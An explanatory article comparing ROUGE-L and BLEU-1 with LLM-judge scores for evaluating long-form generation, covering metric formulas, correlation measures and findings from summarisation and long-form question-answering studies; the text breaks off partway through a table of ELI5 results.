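# Do ROUGE-L and BLEU-1 agree with LLM-judge scores on long-form generation?

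## What the two kinds of score measure, and what it means for them to agree

Automatic evaluation scores machine-generated text without a person reading it. Researchers turned to it because human grading is slow. Lin estimated in *ROUGE* (2004) that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), an American contest for summarisation systems, would take over 3,000 hours of work.

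Many papers now report two kinds of automatic score together. A lexical overlap metric, such as ROUGE-L or BLEU-1, counts the words or word sequences that an output shares with a reference, an example of a good answer written by a person or a model. An LLM judge is a large language model that researchers prompt to grade an output or choose between two outputs. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, classify LLM judges as "peer" evaluation because one text generator assesses another.

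When the same system does better on both kinds of score, readers tend to take one score as confirmation of the other. How much it confirms depends on what each score measures and on what "agree" means. The scores agree when the outputs with more overlap also get better grades from the judge. A ROUGE-L of 0.20 does not contradict a judge's grade of 8 out of 10, because ROUGE-L has no fixed point at which a text becomes good. A meta-evaluation compares a score with human judgements in the same way, and treats the human judgements as the standard.

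These questions are harder to answer for long-form generation, where outputs run from a paragraph to many pages. A page-long answer to an open question can be excellent and share little with the reference beyond the topic's vocabulary, whereas a translated sentence has less room to differ from its reference.

### ROUGE-L and BLEU-1

Lin built ROUGE, a package of several metrics, to score summaries against summaries that people had written. The L in ROUGE-L stands for the longest common subsequence (LCS): the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference X of m words and an output Y of n words:

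recall R = LCS(X, Y) / m

precision P = LCS(X, Y) / n

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) · R · P / (R + β² · P)

Recall is the share of the reference that appears in the output, and precision is the share of the output that comes from the reference. The constant β sets how much recall counts. At β = 1, the formula gives the harmonic mean of the two, which is the F-score that most current papers report. For DUC, Lin made β so large that only recall mattered. This does little harm when every summary is limited to 100 words, but it does much more when length is unlimited, because adding text doesn't lower recall. For example, if an output repeats an 11-word reference word for word and then adds 33 other words, its recall is 1.00, its precision is 0.25, and its F-score is 0.40.

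Lin's example shows the effect of the ordering condition. With "police killed the gunman" as the reference, "police kill the gunman" has three matching words in order and scores 0.75. "The gunman kill police" also has three matching words, but only two are in the right order, so it scores 0.50. Lin points out that the method is limited because it counts only one matching subsequence. "The gunman police killed" contains two matching phrases, "the gunman" and "police killed", but gets credit for only one, so it also scores 0.50.

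For texts of several sentences, Lin compared each reference sentence with every output sentence and pooled the matched words. Suppose a reference sentence has five words, and one output sentence matches the first and second while another matches the first, third and fifth. The pooled match is then four words out of five. Some software instead treats the whole text as one sentence, which can give a different score.

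BLEU comes from machine translation. Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published it in 2002, on the principle that a translation is better the closer it comes to a professional human one. It starts from precision. BLEU-1, the version that looks at single words only, is:

BLEU-1 = BP · p₁

p₁ = (matched words, clipped) / c

BP = 1 if c > r, otherwise exp(1 − r/c)

In these formulas, c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference. Clipping means that a word counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. If the reference contains "the" twice, an output consisting of "the" eleven times has two matches and a precision of 2/11. BP is the brevity penalty, which lowers the scores of outputs shorter than the reference. A single word taken from an 11-word reference has perfect precision, but BP reduces its score to about 0.00005. BLEU-1 has no separate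 penalty for outputs that are too long, but extra words lower the precision. The 44-word output above, which contains the whole reference, gets a BLEU-1 of 0.25.

"BLEU" without a number usually means a stricter score than BLEU-1. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the common form, which is the geometric mean of the precisions for runs of one, two, three and four words, multiplied by the brevity penalty. A geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero, so an output that shares no four-word run with the reference scores zero. *BLEUBERI*, like many other papers, applies smoothing to avoid this.

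Token F1, the usual overlap score in question answering, takes the same clipped matches as BLEU-1, divides them by the output length and by the reference length, and takes the harmonic mean of the two results. It ignores word order. Every word in a common subsequence is also a shared word, so for a pair of sentences ROUGE-L with β = 1 can never exceed token F1, as Lin notes. Any gap between the two scores comes from shared words that appear in a different order. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, which often appear beside ROUGE-L in results tables, count single words and word pairs. Lin defined them as recall, though many papers now report them as F-scores.

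### A reversal and a paraphrase

An example shows where counting words goes wrong. The reference is the 11-word sentence "The committee approved the budget on Tuesday after a long debate."

Replacing "approved" with "rejected" leaves ten of the eleven words matching in the same order, so the longest common subsequence is ten words long. Recall and precision are both 10/11, and so is ROUGE-L. BLEU-1 is also 10/11, or 0.91, because ten of the output's eleven words match after clipping and there is no brevity penalty when the lengths are equal.

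The paraphrase "Following lengthy discussion, councillors passed the spending plan this week" has ten words, and only "the" occurs in the reference. Recall is 1/11 and precision is 1/10, which gives a ROUGE-L of 0.10. BLEU-1 multiplies the precision by exp(1 − 11/10), or 0.905, which gives 0.09.

The table adds a third output, in which the committee and the budget have changed places.

| Output | ROUGE-L (F) | BLEU-1 | Token F1 | BLEU, runs of up to four words | True to the reference? |
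|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee rejected the budget on Tuesday after a long debate | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.74 | No |
| Following lengthy discussion, councillors passed the spending plan this week | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0 without smoothing | Yes, with some detail lost |
| The budget approved the committee on Tuesday after a long debate | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | No |

A competent judge of correctness would reverse the order, because the paraphrase reports the same decision and the sentence with "rejected" reports the opposite one. A strict grader might still take something off the paraphrase for being vaguer about the day and calling the committee "councillors". The only word the paraphrase matches is an article. Question-answering scripts often delete articles before counting, which would make its token F1 zero.

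Both halves of the example are ordinary cases. Ito and colleagues note that the same information can take many wordings, "no one of which is necessarily better than the others", so many tasks need several references. They also point out a weakness of methods that compare keywords, which is that a text can mention all the right objects and still be a bad answer because of a single negation. Additional references help with paraphrase because ROUGE keeps the score for the best-matching reference and BLEU lets a match come from any of them. Extra references do little about negation, since the wording of a false sentence can still be close to that of a true one.

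All of this shows what can happen to one sentence, but how often it happens in real outputs has to be measured. If bad answers mostly differ from the reference by being off topic, and good answers mostly use its terms, word counts will rank them fairly well even though they don't measure meaning.

### The forms of LLM judge

The term "LLM judge" covers a variety of procedures. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge as a function that takes an instruction and one or more outputs and returns a judgement. The instruction contains the original task and the form of the verdict, and may also include a reference or a rubric (a written list of criteria). The judge's response usually consists of an explanation and a verdict that a program can extract.

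In pointwise judging, the model grades a single output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample prompt in which an "expert evaluator" is told to write out its reasoning and then rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise judging, the model picks the better of two outputs, and in listwise judging it ranks a longer set. Judges can favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so Chen and colleagues ran each pairwise comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

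An LLM judge can use a rubric in two ways. It can read the criteria and give one overall grade, or it can give a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and a program adds up the verdicts. With the second method, the judge doesn't have to decide what separates a 6 from a 7. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method as more recent, with the advantage that each task can have its own criteria. For a medical question, these might include "names the maximum daily dose".

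ROUGE-L judges an output solely by comparing it word by word with a reference, whereas an LLM judge can use the reference as a source of facts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says this is most useful in factual tasks where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. Chen and colleagues compared eight judge configurations, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with expert judgements on outputs that averaged about 9,250 tokens (word pieces). When the judges had to decide whether a long chain of reasoning had reached the correct answer, their average accuracy rose from 0.55 with a bare prompt to 0.82 with a reference. On plain-text research reports, a rubric raised average accuracy from 0.55 to 0.71, but it lowered accuracy when the judges had to assess the insight in clinical reviews.

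"The judge gave it 7.2" is an incomplete description, as is "BLEU was 0.31." If the judge reads the reference, its score and ROUGE-L both depend on that text, so a poor or one-sided reference can make both scores wrong on the same outputs.

### Four measures of agreement

Given two lists of scores for the same outputs, researchers mostly summarise the agreement with one of four numbers.

Pearson's r measures how nearly the two lists lie on a straight line. For scores x and y with means x̄ and ȳ:

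r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Pearson's r runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Extreme values can dominate it. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) added one outlier to the data for a noisy, made-up metric. Pearson's r became 0.99, while Kendall's coefficient was 0.82.

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of scores. A metric that ranks all outputs in the same order as the judge has a ρ of 1, even if its values bunch at one end of the scale.

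Kendall's τ compares how two lists of scores order each pair of outputs. A pair is concordant if the same output scores higher in both lists and discordant if a different output scores higher in each. With C concordant and D discordant pairs and no ties, τ = (C − D) / (C + D). The common variant τ_b enlarges the denominator to allow for ties.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the metric orders the same way people do. If there are no ties, it gives the same information as Kendall's τ, which equals twice the accuracy minus one. An accuracy of 0.75 is a τ of 0.50, and random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50 and a τ of 0. The same result can therefore look stronger when reported as accuracy than as τ.

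Pairwise accuracy also lets researchers compare an overlap metric directly with a pairwise judge. Chang and colleagues took chat prompts that each had two answers and a human preference, computed BLEU for both answers, picked the one with the higher score, and counted how often people had preferred it too. Chen and colleagues convert pointwise grades and rankings into preferences in the same way.

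Ties complicate the comparison because they are more common in judge scores than in overlap scores. A judge that grades from 1 to 5 has only five possible scores, so many outputs tie. An overlap score is a fraction with a large denominator, so it seldom repeats. In the translation data that Deutsch and colleagues examined in 2023, GPT-4 gave the same score to both translations in 70% of the English–German pairs. Human graders did so for 53%, and COMET-22, a trained metric with continuous scores, did so for 1.3%. GPT-4 is an old judge now, but any judge with a short scale produces ties.

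How an agreement measure treats ties can decide which metric looks better. Deutsch and colleagues give a small example with six human scores: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One metric returns 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1, which gets one of the fifteen pairs wrong. Another returns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which gives different scores to all six pairs that people had tied. Kendall's τ_b is nearly the same for both metrics, at 0.78 and 0.77. Their version of pairwise accuracy, which counts a correctly predicted tie as correct, is 0.93 for the first and 0.60 for the second. This version would be unfair to metrics that hardly ever tie, so they pair it with tie calibration, which introduces ties into a metric's scores before the comparison.

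### Item level and system level

The same scores can also lead to opposite conclusions about agreement, depending on when researchers average them. At the item level, each output is a data point. At the system level, researchers first average the scores of each system (a model or a method) and then compare the averages. In the invented table below, three systems answer two questions, and people grade the answers from 1 to 5.

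| System | Question 1: human | Question 1: ROUGE-L | Question 2: human | Question 2: ROUGE-L | Average: human | Average: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| B | 2 | 0.35 | 4 | 0.15 | 3 | 0.25 |
| C | 3 | 0.40 | 5 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.30 |

The system averages agree perfectly, with C above B and B above A on both scores and a Pearson's r of 1. Over the six separate answers, however, r is −0.48, and ROUGE-L orders only 6 of the 15 pairs as people do. This happens because Question 2 drew better answers, but those answers can be worded in many ways, so overlap was low for all three systems. In this case, someone could rely on ROUGE-L to find the best system, but would do worse than chance using it to filter out bad answers.

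"Item level" can refer to three calculations. The first pools all outputs, as above. The second computes a correlation among the systems for each question and averages the results, which gives +1 for this table. The third does the same among the questions for each system, which gives −1. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, call these the global, input and item levels, so "item level" in their paper means only the third. They combined these three levels and the system level with Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations, and applied the resulting twelve measures to 32 metrics on six sets of human ratings. No two measures ranked the metrics identically, and changing the grouping mattered more than changing the coefficient.

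System-level correlations tend to look high, but they are based on few data points. Gao and colleagues used datasets with between 5 and 16 systems. When they split the data at random and ranked the metrics on each half, the two rankings correlated at 0.77 if they ranked by pooled Pearson correlation and at 0.49 if they ranked by system-level Spearman correlation.

Lin introduced ROUGE with system-level evidence, which supports less than later users took from it. Lin correlated the average ROUGE scores of the DUC systems with their average human scores. For 100-word summaries of single news documents, with one reference per document, ROUGE-L reached a Pearson correlation of 0.83 on the 2001 data (12 systems) and 0.99 on the 2002 data (14 systems). For 100-word summaries of several documents at once, it reached 0.49 in 2001, which is not distinguishable from zero at the 95% level, because with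 that task's 14 systems a correlation has to exceed about 0.53. The human scores also measured only coverage, meaning how much of the content of one human-written summary appeared in the system's summary. Coverage is close to what ROUGE measures, but far from whether a text is accurate or well argued.

### Why agreement with people does not settle agreement with each other

A study with overlap scores, judge scores and human scores for the same outputs can compare three pairs: metric with human, judge with human, and metric with judge. Many papers have no human scores and report only the relation between metric and judge, implicitly, by listing both scores in a table. Metric and judge scores can each agree fairly well with human scores without agreeing with each other, and agreement between them doesn't show that both are sound.

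For Pearson correlations one can say exactly how much slack there is. Let r₁ be the correlation of the metric with the human scores and r₂ that of the judge with the same human scores. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *When is correlation transitive*, proves that the correlation between metric and judge must lie in the range

r₁ · r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

and that both ends are attainable. Take r₁ = 0.70 and r₂ = 0.76, values that most authors would be content to report. The product is 0.532 and the square root is 0.464. The metric and the judge may therefore correlate at anything from 0.07 to 0.996. With weaker correlations even the sign is open: for 0.30 and 0.50 the range runs from −0.68 to 0.98. A positive relation is certain only if r₁² + r₂² exceeds 1, which for two equal correlations means that each must be above 0.71.

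The proof also shows what fills the gap. Put all three sets of scores on a common scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The metric's scores then split into a part that follows the human scores and a remainder that is uncorrelated with them, and so do the judge's. The correlation between metric and judge is

r₁ · r₂ + q · √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

where q is the correlation between the two remainders. Everything turns on q. If the remainders have nothing to do with each other, q is 0 and the metric and the judge correlate at 0.53. The essay shows that the product is also the value to expect on average when one knows nothing else about the three variables.

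With real scores, we usually know something about the remainders, which hold whatever moves a score but not the human ratings. If long answers score higher on both than people think they deserve, q is positive. It is probably also positive if the judge reads the same reference that ROUGE-L uses. If overlap scores fall on good paraphrases and the judge errs mainly on unfamiliar facts, q may be near zero. A correlation between metric and judge well above the product therefore indicates that both reflect something the human ratings do not. This may be a shared error or real quality that tired or hurried graders missed, and the three correlations alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

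The same reasoning applies to pairwise accuracy. Suppose people compare 100 pairs of answers, with no ties, and the metric picks the answer they preferred in 70 pairs and the judge in 76. If the metric and the judge never err on the same pair, they agree in 46 pairs, where both are right, and disagree in 54. If their errors are independent, they agree in about 60. If the judge errs only where the metric does, they agree in 94, including 24 where both pick the answer that people rejected.

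## Summaries of news, long documents and code

Much of the evidence on summaries comes from one set of human ratings, *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020). It covers summaries of 100 articles from the CNN/DailyMail news corpus, produced by 16 models. The models date from 2017 to 2019, before LLMs became the standard tool for summarisation. Three experts and five crowd workers graded each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence (whether the sentences form an organised whole), consistency (whether the article supports every statement), fluency (whether each sentence reads well) and relevance (whether the summary picks out the important content).

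The correlation between the experts' average scores and the crowd workers' was close to zero. The experts gave one clean, accurate summary full marks on all four dimensions, while the crowd workers' averages for it were between 3.4 and 3.8. A metric's agreement with human judgement therefore depends on which group did the grading, and later studies have mostly used the experts' scores. Agreement among the experts was itself modest at first, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). It rose to 0.71 after a second round in which they rechecked outlying scores and could see each other's scores.

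### ROUGE-L on SummEval

Fabbri and colleagues compared metrics with expert ratings at the system level, using 11 references per article. Kendall's τ between ROUGE-L and the experts was 0.07 for coherence, 0.15 for consistency, 0.26 for fluency and 0.24 for relevance. At a τ of 0.07, ROUGE-L ordered only about 54% of system pairs as the experts did. BLEU did about as badly, with 0.12, 0.07, 0.33 and 0.22. ROUGE-1 did much better (0.25, 0.53, 0.52 and 0.41), so a finding about one ROUGE variant can't be assumed to hold for another. Summary length, which requires no reference, matched ROUGE-L on fluency and beat it on consistency (τ = 0.43).

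Two systems had higher ROUGE-L scores than Lead-3 even though the experts rated them less coherent. Lead-3 copies the first three sentences of the article. The experts rated it highly, at 4.16 for coherence and 4.14 for relevance, but its ROUGE-L was 0.361. Improve-abs came last with the experts on all four dimensions, yet its ROUGE-L was 0.373. Fast-abs-rl, which was trained with ROUGE-L as a reward, reached 0.381, but its coherence score of 2.38 was the second lowest.

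The references are part of the problem. Those in CNN/DailyMail are bullet points from the news site joined into a paragraph, and some include click-bait for other articles. The experts rated them 3.26 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance, compared with 4.18 and 4.25 for summaries by BART, one of the better models. A BART summary could easily get worse by becoming more like such a reference. But bad references can't be the whole explanation, because ten of the 11 references used to calculate the τ values above came from a separate collection.

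### How G-Eval grades a summary

In 2023 several groups tried LLM judges on the same ratings. The best known is G-Eval, which Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It grades one dimension at a time:

1. The researchers write a prompt that describes the task and defines the criterion. For coherence they used SummEval's own definition.
2. From this prompt the model writes its own list of evaluation steps, such as identifying the article's main points and checking whether the summary presents them in a logical order.
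3. The model receives the prompt, the steps, the article and the summary, and fills in a form with a number from 1 to 5.
4. A program weights each possible grade by the probability that the model assigns to it, and adds up the results: score = Σ p(sᵢ) · sᵢ.

The last step reduces ties between summaries, which are common because models tend to answer with whole numbers and often favour one, such as 3. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 answers and used the frequency of each score instead. If 12 answers are 3 and 8 are 4, the final score is their average, 3.4.

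G-Eval uses the article but no reference summary, so a bad reference can't distort its scores the way it distorts ROUGE-L's. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler prompt that asked for all four grades at once, also without a reference, and reported system-level results too. The table combines the two studies and gives all results as Spearman correlations with the experts. Item-level correlations are calculated among the summaries of each article, then averaged over the articles.

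| Dimension | ROUGE-L, item level | G-Eval with GPT-4, item level | ROUGE-L, system level | ChatGPT, system level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.128 | 0.582 | 0.138 | 0.832 |
| Consistency | 0.115 | 0.507 | 0.112 | 0.833 |
| Fluency | 0.105 | 0.506 | 0.306 | 0.889 |
| Relevance | 0.311 | 0.547 | 0.362 | 0.901 |

The LLM judges do best in every comparison. ROUGE-L is strongest on relevance at both levels, which makes sense because a reference shows which facts its writer thought important, but not whether another text is well organised.

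Liu and colleagues report an average of 0.514 for G-Eval, although their four figures for the separate dimensions average 0.54. ROUGE-L averages 0.165. UniEval, a much smaller model trained for evaluation, reached 0.474, so most of the gap between ROUGE-L and G-Eval did not require an LLM judge. Removing the steps that G-Eval generates for itself lowered its average only from 0.514 to 0.500.

Removing the probability weighting lowered the average Spearman correlation to 0.502 but raised Kendall's τ from 0.418 to 0.446. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to ties and warn against comparing that τ with those of other metrics. This is a real example of the problem described in the previous section, in which the treatment of ties decides which scorer looks better.

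ROUGE-L tracks factual consistency better when summaries stick closely to their source's wording. Liu and colleagues also used QAGS, a dataset in which people checked summaries for unsupported statements. On the CNN/DailyMail half, where summaries stay close to the article's wording, ROUGE-L had a Pearson correlation of 0.36 with the human scores, and G-Eval with GPT-4 had 0.63. On the XSum half, where summaries rephrase more, ROUGE-L's correlation fell to 0.02, while G-Eval's fell only to 0.56.

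### Objections to the judges of 2023

The 2023 versions of GPT-4 and ChatGPT are outdated, and so are the exact figures. Researchers' objections to them as judges are still worth knowing, because several concern the judging procedure as much as the model.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, examined 1,200 summaries from the 12 SummEval systems that write their own sentences. They asked the judge to give a reason before each grade. On average, GPT-4 graded higher than the experts on coherence (4.35 against 3.35) and relevance (4.65 against 3.72), but lower on fluency (4.29 against 4.61). Adding a point to every expert grade would leave the ranking unchanged, so high grading does harm mainly when grades reach the top of the scale. GPT-4 gave all 100 summaries from one system a 5 for consistency. These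 grades were close to the experts' average of 4.96, but they could not be used to rank the summaries.

The judges also marked summaries down for faults unrelated to the criterion being graded. GPT-4 called one summary grammatically correct but gave it 3 for fluency because it contained too little information about the incident. Shen and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave irrelevant reasons of this kind in 42% of its consistency grades for the weakest system and in 10% of those for T5, a stronger one. A fluency score may therefore partly measure completeness. ROUGE-L doesn't have this problem because it gives a single score rather than one for each criterion.

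More seriously, the judges agreed less with the experts on better systems. The Spearman correlation between GPT-4's relevance grades and the experts' was 0.50 on summaries from Improve-abs, the worst system, and 0.005 on those from Pegasus, one of the best. Across the 12 systems, the rank correlation between a system's quality and the judge's agreement with the experts was −0.96. For consistency, such a decline could be a ceiling effect, because the best systems average over 4.9 out of 5, which leaves almost no variation to detect. A ceiling effect explains less of the decline for relevance, where even the best average is 4.26. ROUGE's agreement with the experts did not decline significantly, but it was low to begin with.

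The same pattern appears when the scores are used to pick the better of two systems. The 12 systems form 66 pairs. Averaged over the four dimensions, ROUGE-L matched the experts' choice in 37 pairs, ROUGE-1 in 45, GPT-4 in 56 and ChatGPT in 58.5. Among the 11 pairs with the closest human scores, the averages were 4.25 for ROUGE-L, 6.75 for GPT-4 and 7 for ChatGPT. Papers that propose a new method usually compare closely matched systems.

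Changing the prompt could erase the judges' advantage. When Gao, Ruan and colleagues added definitions of the four dimensions and step-by-step instructions, both taken from the human graders' guidelines, ChatGPT's system-level correlation fell from 0.83 to −0.15 for consistency and from 0.90 to −0.08 for relevance. The item-level correlations fell much less, from 0.44 to 0.34 for consistency and from 0.43 to 0.40 for relevance. With so few systems, a slight shift in their average scores is enough to change the ranking, so a high system-level correlation with one prompt is weak evidence that another prompt will also produce one.

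In *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation*, Chiang and Lee (2023) found one change that reliably helped: asking ChatGPT to explain its rating. The form of the request still matters. Shen and colleagues compared asking for a reason and then a grade with asking for a choice among five ready-made descriptions. Giving a reason first agreed better with the experts on consistency and relevance, while choosing a description did better on coherence and fluency.

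G-Eval may also be biased towards summaries written by GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues used it to score news summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5 that people had already compared. On average, it scored the GPT-3.5 summaries higher, even in the group where people had preferred the freelancers' summaries. But the human judges barely agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07), so the experiment can't settle whether G-Eval was biased or the summaries were too similar in quality to rank reliably.

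LLM judges did not always have a wide lead over ROUGE on other data. Gao, Ruan and colleagues also tested 12 methods, including ChatGPT, on pairs of summaries from which people had chosen the better one. No method matched the human choice in more than 62% of the pairs.

### What happens when the reference changes

Most summarisation datasets have one reference per text, and another competent writer would have written a different one. *References Matter* (2025) measures how much this variation matters. It uses SummEval, which has 11 references per article; GUMSum, which has five for each of 48 documents in 12 genres; and DUC2004, which has four very short references for most of its 489 news stories.

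When each human-written summary is scored against the others for the same text, the average ROUGE-L is 0.29 on SummEval, 0.27 on GUMSum and 0.25 on DUC2004. Competent people wrote these summaries as instructed, so a ROUGE-L of 0.29 for a model does not indicate poor quality. On SummEval, the ROUGE-1 scores of the best- and worst-scoring human summaries of the same article differ by about 35 points out of 100 on average, while the scores of all the tested models' outputs differ by less than 20.

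To see how this affects rankings, the researchers drew one reference at random for each text, ranked the systems by average score, and repeated this 100 times. They then computed Kendall's τ between the rankings.

| Metric | SummEval, 16 older systems | GUMSum, 4 LLMs | DUC2004, 4 LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| BLEU | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| BLEURT | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

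ROUGE-L's τ of 0.55 on SummEval means that switching between two equally legitimate sets of references reverses the order of more than a fifth of system pairs. On GUMSum the share is about a third, although four systems are too few for a precise figure. BLEURT, a neural metric trained on human ratings, is much steadier even though it uses the same references. DUC2004 is the exception, probably because its summaries could be no longer than 75 characters. More references make ROUGE more stable. BERTScore compares word meanings through a neural network, and on SummEval ROUGE needed five to ten references to become as stable as BERTScore was with one.

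This instability limits what any correlation with a judge can show. If a paper uses a single reference, adding a second might change whether ROUGE-L and an LLM judge rank its systems the same way.

In *References Matter*, three trained students graded GUMSum summaries written by people, Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 and a small Llama 3 model. ROUGE, BLEU and the other reference-based metrics had weak or no correlation with these grades at the item level, and adding references did not help as it had for the older systems. The students often rated the models' summaries above the human-written ones, and they chose Claude's as the best in 17% of cases, against 9% for a human-written one. Similarity to a human-written summary is a poor measure of quality once a model's summary is just as good. The paper did not test an LLM judge, so its results are evidence against ROUGE-L but do not show that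 a judge would have done better on the same summaries.

### Longer documents and other domains

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) went beyond short news articles in *UniSumEval*. They collected 225 texts from nine domains, some over 10,000 words long, and had nine models summarise each. Annotators did three narrower tasks instead of giving an impression from 1 to 5, which gave three scores. Faithfulness is the share of summary sentences without a factual error, completeness is the share of the text's key facts that appear in the summary, and conciseness is the share of summary sentences that contain a key fact.

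Their best judge was G-Eval+, a version of G-Eval that runs on GPT-4-turbo with prompts adapted to these definitions. The table gives its Pearson correlations with the human completeness scores across all summaries in each domain. The ninth domain, booking conversations, has no references, so it has no ROUGE scores.

| Domain | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-1 | G-Eval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
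| How-to guides | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.61 |
| Government reports | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Medical literature | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Science fiction | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Daily conversations | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.56 |
| Interviews | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.63 |
| Meetings | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

Word overlap tracks completeness fairly well in the three domains of long written documents (government reports, medical papers and science fiction). On government reports, ROUGE-1 tracks it slightly better than the judge does. Summaries in these domains leave out most of the key facts, covering on average 33% in reports, 38% in medical papers and 23% in science fiction. When coverage is that low, a summary that mentions more of the document's names and terms probably does contain more of its facts. Lin first validated ROUGE in a similar situation. Length alone isn't enough, because interviews and meetings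 are also long and ROUGE-L is useless on them.

ROUGE-L's advantage does not extend to faithfulness, where it ranges from 0.03 to 0.26 across the domains, while G-Eval+ ranges from 0.38 to 0.63. Both do poorly on conciseness, where ROUGE-L is ahead on news, with 0.18 against 0.11 for G-Eval+.

Two features of the design favour the judge. First, to help annotators with long texts, Lee and colleagues showed them an LLM's verdict and reasoning for each sentence before asking whether the sentence was accurate. This raised agreement among the annotators from 0.28 to 0.63. The annotators overturned 19% of the errors the LLM had flagged, but their labels are no longer independent of what an LLM would say. Second, the key facts began as a GPT-4-turbo draft that people then checked. The judge's errors and the annotators' may therefore be correlated. Lee and colleagues also kept only texts on which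 at least one model seemed to have invented something, so the figures describe difficult material.

*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, covering 14 automatic metrics and several LLM judges on seven datasets. The texts range from short news stories to scientific, government and legal documents of up to 27,000 words, and people annotated more than 1,500 summaries. ROUGE and BLEU correlated weakly or negatively with the human judgements. LLM judges and neural metrics designed for summaries did substantially better, especially on linguistic quality.

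This seems to conflict with the UniSumEval figures for reports, but the two studies asked people for different things. Shared vocabulary can help predict which key facts a summary contains, but not what grade people give it for clarity, one of the criteria in *LLM-ReSum*. An overlap score can therefore seem useful on long documents in one study and worthless in another without either study being wrong.

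Nguyen and colleagues also used their judge to revise summaries. After the judge graded a summary, they gave its criticisms to the model that had written the summary, and the model rewrote the text. People preferred the rewritten version in 89% of cases. This is indirect evidence that readers agree with the judge's criticisms. A ROUGE-L score could not have been used this way because it contains no criticisms.

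### When the human graders use the reference too

The survey *GPTEval* (2023) reports that on the news dataset REALSumm, ROUGE-1 correlated with human scores more highly than any other method, including ChatGPT as a judge, both at the item level and over the pooled data. In the same comparison, ChatGPT slightly outperformed the other methods on SummEval.

The reason lies in how people produced the REALSumm scores. The researchers broke each reference summary into short factual statements. Annotators then marked which of these statements a model's summary contained, and the share it contained became its score. A summary got no credit for excellent points that the reference lacked. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) explains that this procedure has a "lexical bias" because summaries closer to the reference get higher human scores, which almost guarantees that ROUGE does well. The SummEval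 graders scored each summary directly, and ROUGE's advantage disappeared there.

ROUGE can agree with human raters because the raters were instructed to do roughly what ROUGE does. That agreement is useful to someone who needs to know whether particular facts made it into a summary, but it is weak evidence of whether readers would find the summary good.

The evidence conflicts for summaries of computer code, which are short descriptions of what a function or program does. A 2025 study found conventional metrics closer to human scores than LLM judges, while a 2026 review of code summarisation reports the opposite tendency. Different grading tasks could explain this too. If graders compare a description with the original programmer's comment, overlap metrics have the same advantage they had on REALSumm. An LLM judge that can read the code should do better when graders also read it and ask whether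 the description is correct and useful.

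## Long answers to open questions: ELI5 and expert preferences

Two good answers to an open question such as "What causes traffic?" may differ in content as well as wording because, unlike summaries, they aren't limited to a source text. The best-known data for this task come from ELI5, a Reddit forum whose name is short for "Explain Like I'm Five". The version in the KILT benchmark has about 273,000 training examples, 1,507 validation questions and 600 test questions. Each validation question has about 12 answers from forum users as references.

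### Two non-answers on the leaderboard

In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) describe a system that took first place on KILT's public leaderboard for ELI5. It retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs and wrote answers of 187 tokens on average. To interpret its score, they measured lower bounds, which are scores anyone can get without doing the task, and upper bounds. For the lower bounds, they scored the question repeated five times and an answer to a randomly chosen training question. For the upper bounds, they scored human answers against the other human answers to the same question.

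| Output | ROUGE-L, validation | Token F1, validation | ROUGE-L, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a random training question | 0.162 | 0.178 | 0.155 |
| Question repeated five times | 0.200 | 0.166 | 0.169 |
| RAG (earlier retrieval system) | 0.161 | 0.172 | 0.141 |
| BART + DPR (earlier retrieval system) | 0.185 | 0.188 | 0.174 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 0.244 | 0.256 | 0.232 |
| Longest human answer | 0.212 | 0.267 | – |
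| Best-matching pair of human answers | 0.262 | 0.295 | – |

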